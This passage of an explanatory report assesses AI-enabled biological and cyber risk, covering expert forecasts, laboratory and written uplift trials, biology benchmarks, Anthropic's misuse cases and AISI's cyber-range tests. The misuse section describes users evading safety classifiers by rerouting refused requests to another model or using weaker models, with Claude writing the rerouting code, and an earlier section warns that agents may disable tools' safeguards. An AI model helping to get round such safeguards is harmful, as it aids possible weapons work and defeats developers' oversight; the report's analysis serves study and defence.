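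Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the last step. By communal knowledge she means something that a team builds up together and no member fully has, so it largely disappears when the team breaks up. A model cannot supply that just because it was trained on a lot of text. The two accounts use the same word in different senses, and each may be right in its own sense. How much communal knowledge in her sense matters depends on the attacker's aim. A state that wants a reliable weapon in quantity needs a functioning organisation, while a few people making a small amount of a known virus might need much less of one.

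She also argues that a novice cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice needs adapting to the local water, equipment and reagents. The first point was stronger when models made more mistakes. One of her own examples also weakens it. Biologists say that cells look "happy" without being able to say what they mean, but a model that reads images can learn that judgement from labelled pictures without an explanation. Righetti notes that models can already often tell from a photograph what went wrong in an experiment. The second point holds up better, because somebody still has to repeat the work until it succeeds, and advice does not make that person's hands steadier. The best tests of this dispute so far are trials that put novices in a real wet lab, a laboratory where people handle living or chemical material, and their results do not fully support either side.

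### Chatbots, agents and design tools

One danger is that AI could let more people do what experts already can. Specialised biological design tools raise a different one. These models are trained on data such as protein structures or genomes, and they predict how biological molecules will behave or propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines, but they might also help an attacker make a pathogen worse than any now known. That would increase the harm an attack could cause, even if the number of capable attackers stayed the same.

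In 2024 there were good reasons to discount this. Peppin and colleagues found that the tools still failed in unexpected ways outside simulations, that the data needed to improve them was expensive and often proprietary, and that only skilled people could use them well. They concluded that the main risk came from states and other sophisticated users. Even these users would have trouble, since well-resourced Soviet scientists had found it very difficult to produce new strains with the properties they wanted.

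Agents, meaning general-purpose models that plan and carry out tasks with other software, weaken the point about skilled users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that a person working without an agent has to know which tool suits the problem, how to prepare its inputs, how to run it from a command line and how to interpret its output. Agents can already do some of this. A novice who couldn't use a design tool may be able to ask an agent to run it, and an expert may be able to combine several tools that would otherwise take a team to run. The same system could therefore increase both the number of potential attackers and the most harm an attack could do.

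This is a newer concern partly because evaluators can miss it if they test a chatbot and a design tool separately and find each fairly harmless. The Forum also warns that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, and may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. A law that covers general-purpose models but not specialised ones therefore covers only part of the combination.

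Someone still has to turn a design on a computer into something physical and test whether it works. A University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats calls this move into the physical world a significant pinch point. Cloud laboratories, which the Forum mentions, may make this easier by running experiments for remote customers. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* judges that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening, though it gives reasons, such as unscreened suppliers and insiders, rather than measurements.

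### A few experts or many novices?

A simple formula helps to show whose abilities matter most:

**expected deaths a year = people with intent × share who try in a year × chance of success × deaths if they succeed**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 skilled people want to start an epidemic, and one in ten of each group tries in a given year. That makes 100 attempts by novices and one by a skilled person. Each attempt has to clear five obstacles, and an attempt that clears them all kills 100,000 people. A novice has a one in ten chance at each obstacle, so one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. A skilled person has an even chance at four of them and a one in ten chance at the fifth, so one attempt in 160 succeeds.

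| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Novices, AI removes one obstacle | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Novices, AI removes three obstacles | 100 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Skilled person without AI | 1 | 1 in 160 | 625 |
| Skilled person, AI removes the hardest obstacle | 1 | 1 in 16 | 6,250 |

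Removing one obstacle multiplies both groups' chances of success by ten, but it adds 5,625 expected deaths through the skilled person and only 900 through the novices. Someone who lacks only one thing gains most from being given it, while a novice still faces the other four obstacles. Once the model helps with most of the obstacles, the novices become by far the larger danger because there are so many of them.

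If a developer waits for novices to succeed in safety trials before restricting a model, the model may already have been helping partly trained people for some time.

Righetti works through a more detailed version, using estimates instead of invented numbers. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them. Among people who could afford the equipment, about 150,000 have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have neither. Righetti guesses that 20 per cent of the first group, 1 per cent of the second and 0.1 per cent of the third could make a virus in a laboratory. A future model that coached people through the work and the planning might raise those shares to 40, 11 and 1 per cent.

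Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf would then rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Righetti's central figures imply that people with doctorates, who make up fewer than one in a thousand of the total, account for more than half of the risk today. With the coach, they would account for less than a fifth of it, and people with bachelor's degrees would account for most of it.

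The higher estimate has a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the exact figure is unreliable. The weakest input is probably the share of capable people who would try, which Righetti puts at less than one in a million a year. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* points out that this share could rise if a model makes the work look achievable. But Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month's effort, only about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. A model that helps only people who persist for a year would therefore add few successful novices, and it would have to make the work quick to add many.

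### What experts forecast

Cyber-risk researchers can check their estimates against decades of recorded breaches. Biology has no comparable record, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, so estimates of biological risk depend on experts reasoning about attacks that have not happened.

The largest attempt to collect such judgements on AI is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

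Most participants did not expect a model to pass the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025. An expert who learns this might decide that the danger is close, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed, so we can't conclude that the experts' real estimate is now 1.5 per cent.

Experts estimated the effect of safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with a package of them. The package combined protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that frontier models keep their weights private, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. This is encouraging, since it brings the risk almost back to the baseline. But the lower estimate assumes that there are no open-weight frontier models, and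 developers already publish the weights of strong models.

Only about 3 per cent of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the danger. Righetti's estimates do not provide independent support, because Righetti helped to run the survey and used its answers in the model of lone-wolf attacks.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence for either figure. The chance of that happening would be 97 per cent if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, and still 86 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent. The forecasts are more useful for comparisons, such as which abilities worry experts most and which safeguards they expect to work, and for identifying the assumptions behind people's disagreements.

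Forecasts about laboratory skill can be checked much sooner. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial testing whether language models help novices with molecular biology. They then looked at how the respondents revised their views of biological risk after learning the results.

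In a broader survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered any event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Because the threshold is as low as 50 deaths, this ranking shows which causes are likely to produce such an event first, and an engineered epidemic could rank low but still be the deadliest.

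## What have experiments and misuse reports shown about AI help with biology?

Researchers have tested AI help with biology on written questions, in planning exercises and, much more rarely, in the laboratory. The results differ so much that both supporters and opponents of restriction can cite them. Most of the differences stem from who took part, which models they had, and what counted as success.

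### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory work, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti, whose estimates of lone-wolf attacks appear in the previous section, was one of the two senior authors.

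The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

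The study modelled how a virus is built from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

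| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to whether participants completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected one, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish.

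But the main comparison rests on the nine people who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, their rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the AI group would have come out ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, attributes the low completion rate to the requirement that participants succeed at every core task. Someone with a 40 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks has only about a 6 per cent chance of completing them all.

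Too few novices finished to tell whether AI helped or hindered them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that far more people would finish. Given the completion rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

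Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement task outside the core. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 per cent chance that it helped at all. This analysis uses more of the evidence than the main comparison, but they chose the method after seeing the results, so the finding is more likely to depend on a lucky choice.

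The top of the range is the most useful for policy, because even if AI had multiplied the internet group's completion rate by 2.6, about five novices in six would still have failed. So the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they added no risk. In the formula from the previous section, multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 raises expected deaths by 40 per cent if nothing else changes.

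### How far people got

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps, because counting only completed tasks hides the difference between someone who nearly succeeded and someone who never started. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days earlier on average. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

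The result of 21 out of 22 is less overwhelming than it sounds. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start carries through to the later counts. The finding is still relevant to the danger because a determined attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, and a novice whom AI helps to get started might finish in the fourth month.

Over the eight weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

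The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study at home or ask a friend, and a student paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone committed to an attack. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication but no authority over the design, and the blind assessment would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

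An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had broadly similar results but was too small to be conclusive. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reasons to doubt that tacit knowledge, which sceptics had predicted would protect against misuse, fully explains the main trial's result. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests for AI models, and reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks with researchers from RAND.

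The reanalysis focused on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group were counted as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked in their final attempts, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21.

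The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed in the lab even with the right plan. Still, the models gave a lot of wrong advice on a problem that could be solved entirely on paper, where they should have performed best.

This changes what the trial implies about later models, because developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can correct a novice's poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by their colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), goes further and calls lab inexperience a weak security strategy. But nobody seems to have published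 a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Novices would probably gain more from these models than from the 2025 ones, but any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

### Why novices did so much better on a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means on a computer. They gave novices eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that also had expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had worked without it.

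Those results call for some caution. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, while 47 people with a scientific background did the longer coding problems, usually one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. *Novice Uplift?* (undated), a critique on a personal blog, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so they usually got the answer wrong even with AI. These points don't explain the effect away, because even the bottom of the range is well over double.

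The two studies used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap in their results. Part of the explanation is that scores in one study started much lower, which left more room for improvement. A score of 5 per cent can easily quadruple. In the laboratory, 55 per cent of the internet group managed the cell culture task with the help of sources such as YouTube, so even an AI group in which everybody succeeded would have scored only 1.8 times as high.

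The DNA task did leave plenty of room for improvement, because few people completed it without AI. The models' wrong advice and the bench work both seem to have held people back. A written test doesn't include bench work, but in a laboratory people must still do it even with a perfect plan, and one bad answer can waste a week before anyone notices.

Both studies also found that people are poor at getting help from a model. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. Novices could do better with practice, or with agents that do more of the work, even if the models don't improve.

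Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This figure is based on the participants' own impressions and applies to the safeguards of 2025.

### Trials with trained biologists

The first trials that included trained people found little benefit from AI help. In 2024, researchers at RAND had people plan biological attacks on paper, with and without language models, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists gained more than the students, with accuracy rising by 0.88 points out of ten compared with 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. RAND's participants used public models that often refused to help, whereas OpenAI supplied a version that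 refused less often. The models in both trials are now several generations old, so the results are out of date.

Later results come mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic reported that, on a written exercise in reconstructing a virus, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, as with the internet alone. Nobody produced a complete protocol in a similar exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in 2026. Graders also counted the "critical failures" in each plan. *Section 2* (undated), an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card's test results, gives averages of 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

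People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older of the two Opus models. The most likely explanation is chance, since the Mythos Preview trials had only 33 participants, and small differences between one model and the next are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

Counting mistakes is also an imperfect way to measure danger. A plan with four fatal mistakes will fail, and so will one with seven, so the average number can drop over several generations of models without making an attack more likely. The danger could then rise quickly as the average nears zero. A trained person also doesn't need a perfect plan, because they may notice a mistake while reading it, or find and correct it after an experiment fails. Graders who judge only the written plan cannot see these corrections.

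In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. According to *Section 2*, graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much better than it would have been without the model.

The newest results, from November 2026, concern Claude Mythos 5.2. The public version of the same underlying model, Fable 5.2, has stricter safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the system card at length, describes an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without the model they could not have done the work in the 16 hours allowed.

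Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes the model as highly capable of reviewing literature and analysing data, but a poor judge of what is new and which technical details matter. A novice cannot supply that judgement, though an experienced scientist may be able to. The time savings are based on estimates of what people could have done without the model, which is hard to judge from memory. A control group would have allowed the savings to be measured directly.

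Anthropic has a formal threshold for models that could replace or greatly speed up rare experts, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not cross it. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have counted as crossing it, and doubts that this kind of exercise would detect a model that did. In September 2026, Anthropic chose to assume the worst about a lesser threat, treating Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, though not to replace rare experts.

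The end product of all these exercises was a document. No public trial appears to have compared experienced biologists doing the laboratory work with and without AI. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because people with training face the fewest remaining obstacles.

### What rising test scores leave open

The best-known written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) gives this result as one reason for running the laboratory trial. Scores have kept rising. The summary of the Mythos Preview card reports scores of 57 per cent for that model, 48 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 22 per cent for the experts.

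Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones, so one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. The experts' score of about a fifth is therefore not a measure of how much virology they understand. The test is still a fair comparison between models and experts because both are scored under the same rules.

The test is less informative about novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions, in technical language that already contains the relevant facts. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know which facts are relevant. The novices in the trial used several models, including the one that beat 94 per cent of virologists, and on average these models helped them only modestly.

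Models also do worse when the questions look more like ordinary laboratory work. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an older biology test, replaced some multiple-choice questions with open ones and made models find the relevant papers and files themselves. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent, depending on the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked models to work out what to change. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59 per cent, and the others scored 34 to 47 per cent.

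Developers have begun to test these messier skills too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw data, because images chosen for scientific papers are tidier than what researchers see every day. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to run as much as possible of a simulated laboratory project by itself, on three harmless organisms. Tests like this address the worry about agents more directly because the model does the work itself instead of advising a novice, though a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

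Test scores can also understate what a model can do. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one number, has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, but some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse to answer the risky questions. Their lower scores reflect these safeguards, and anyone who gets around them may still have access to the ability.

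SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (undated) uses the index to argue that biology may soon produce a shock like the one Mythos Preview caused in cybersecurity, when policymakers suddenly had to deal with a model that could attack important software. SecureBio expects the biological version to be harder to recognise, because a model can demonstrate within minutes that it can break into a computer, whereas a dangerous ability in biology takes effect only through someone's physical work. It therefore doubts that there will be a single clear threshold to watch for, and wants independent testers in place beforehand.

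The advice to prepare is sound, but the comparison with hacking doesn't establish that the shock is close. SecureBio's chart shows biological scores following cyber scores upwards. In hacking, a higher score has often meant that a model could break into more systems. Nobody has measured how much a higher biology score increases the number of people who can make a virus, and the laboratory trial suggests that the increase was small in 2025.

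### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Tests measure what people could do with a model, but there is less evidence of what they have actually tried. Most of that evidence became public in September 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons. The five cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

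The first began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Such work is dual use because vaccine developers can also learn from it. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

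Anthropic investigated and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the system so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, so Anthropic infers that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

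In the second case, a researcher used thousands of messages over weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked this, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. It also thought the research group probably had the virus in its laboratory and so might have been able to carry out the plan.

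A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher had an explicit medical purpose but was building tools that could also design paralysing agents. The other told Claude to keep the identities of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The classifiers allowed most of this work by design, because they mainly guard against novices who want to make known mass-casualty weapons.

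### What the cases show about intent, detection and harm

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It writes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that has both good and bad uses. It adds that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Since users themselves may not know what their work is for, a company is unlikely to be able to tell from their messages.

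Scientists in a country where Anthropic offers no service have to disguise their location to use Claude for anything, even a study of wheat, so the disguise is weak evidence of a sinister purpose. The military institute and the deliberately vague reports are more troubling, although armies also employ vaccine researchers, and scientists keep secrets from competitors. Anthropic may have better grounds for suspicion than it published, but outsiders cannot check.

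The record on detection is mixed. The classifier caught the chikungunya request, and in the bird flu case the safeguards limited the researcher to models that were little use. But bans lasted only days, and users could take refused requests elsewhere. Anthropic thinks that filters alone cannot separate good from bad work of this kind, and that only verified users should get the strongest biological abilities. In August 2026, it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that it sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model instead.

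None of the five cases led to any recorded harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do research with dangerous uses, and explicitly not as evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. That seems right. The search covered only institutions Anthropic already distrusted, so it cannot show how common such research is among other users.

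The cases don't include a terrorist or a lone wolf, the focus of most public debate. That is not very reassuring, because Anthropic chose a few notable examples and sees only its own customers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no record with any company.

### How near is the risk?

With the models of mid-2025, a complete beginner still seemed far from being able to make a dangerous virus. A beginner is probably closer with the models of late 2026, which give better advice and can do more of the work themselves, but someone still has to do the laboratory work, and nobody has measured the change. The laboratory trial does not prove that today's models are safe, because it tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Its results took six months to appear after the last session. If models keep improving at the present speed, a regulator who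 waits for the next trial will again get results about outdated models.

The more immediate danger is probably a person or group with some training and access to a laboratory. Models already save such people days of reading and analysis, and the cases from September show that scientists in state institutions will go to some trouble to get this help. Whether it shortens the time needed to make a weapon depends on the laboratory work, for which there are no public measurements. Trials in which partly trained people use current models to work with harmless organisms would do more to settle the question than another benchmark.

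For now, restrictions on biological help are precautionary. Nobody has publicly shown that AI made a biological attack possible for someone who could not have carried it out otherwise. But while Anthropic says it could show that its 2025 models fell short of giving dangerous help, companies can no longer show this for their best models, and a single failure in biology could do enormous harm. That is a reasonable case for limiting a narrow set of answers and checking who receives them, but a much weaker one for keeping a whole model from the public, since most of what a model can do is unrelated to biological attacks.

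## How well do frontier models attack computer networks in tests?

Hacking tests come closer to the feared harm than biology tests do. A computer attack needs no laboratory work, so a model can carry it out itself. Testers can put the model on a simulated company network and see whether it takes control. By late 2026 the best models took control every time on the hardest simulated network that the British government's testers had built, although nobody was trying to stop them.

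### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. They are cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them useful for tracking progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked frontier models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

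Small differences in these scores mean little. In an AISI comparison reported by gentic.news, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent on expert puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the gap between the two published scores for Mythos Preview.

Puzzles also test one skill at a time, and the player knows that a solution exists. Someone attacking a real organisation has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and may spend days on an approach that fails.

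A second kind of test uses software that people run. Testers may give the model a known flaw and ask for a working attack. ExploitBench does this with 20 serious flaws from past versions of the Chrome browser, according to the security company MindFort. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, scored 100 per cent. It scored only 39 per cent on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze. The model may have read about the older flaws during training, or the recent ones may simply be harder. Either way, the 39 per cent score is the better guide to how the model would do with an unfamiliar flaw. Even that score is worrying, because an attacker may need only one flaw that works.

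Testers can also ask a model to find flaws that nobody knows about. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. The model could not have memorized these flaws, and nobody had planted them. Still, a few successes don't show how often the model fails or how much the experts steered it.

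The third kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to plan an attack, carry it through many steps and recover when something goes wrong. Few ranges exist because they take months to build and each attempt can run for hours. They are the best available test of whether a model can conduct a whole attack.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's first corporate cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company with a planted attack path. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

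AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version, and completed a range with industrial equipment that the first version had failed to complete. With only ten attempts each, the higher score on The Last Ones could be luck. The industrial range is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed it before.

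AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, though it was unclear whether they had started a faster one or made a single jump.

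The next major result suggests that progress continued. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately add a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Range | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median cost of a success |
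|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The five hours reported in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Some reports contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 (2026) rightly objects in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that this compares passing a test with building one, and that the useful comparison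 would be with human attackers.

AISI gave the models only a goal. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. This may matter more than the completion rate, because defenders can prepare for known methods much more easily than for new ones.

### How much the conditions helped

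AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The range had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a network error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The models had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

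The error did not make the range easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, apparently had the same head start and still failed every attempt. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability.

The range also differed from a real company's network in several other ways. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no employees using it. Its size made it easier to navigate but also meant there were fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which real attackers would have. It is hard to say whether these differences made the test easier or harder overall.

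### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Sol and earlier models reached only "High". GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating.

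AISI believes its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition. Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, are less clear. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's network followed many good security practices, but no one was defending it and the models had a head start. Someone who thinks a hardened target must include people who respond to alarms could reasonably doubt that any public test has shown Critical ability.

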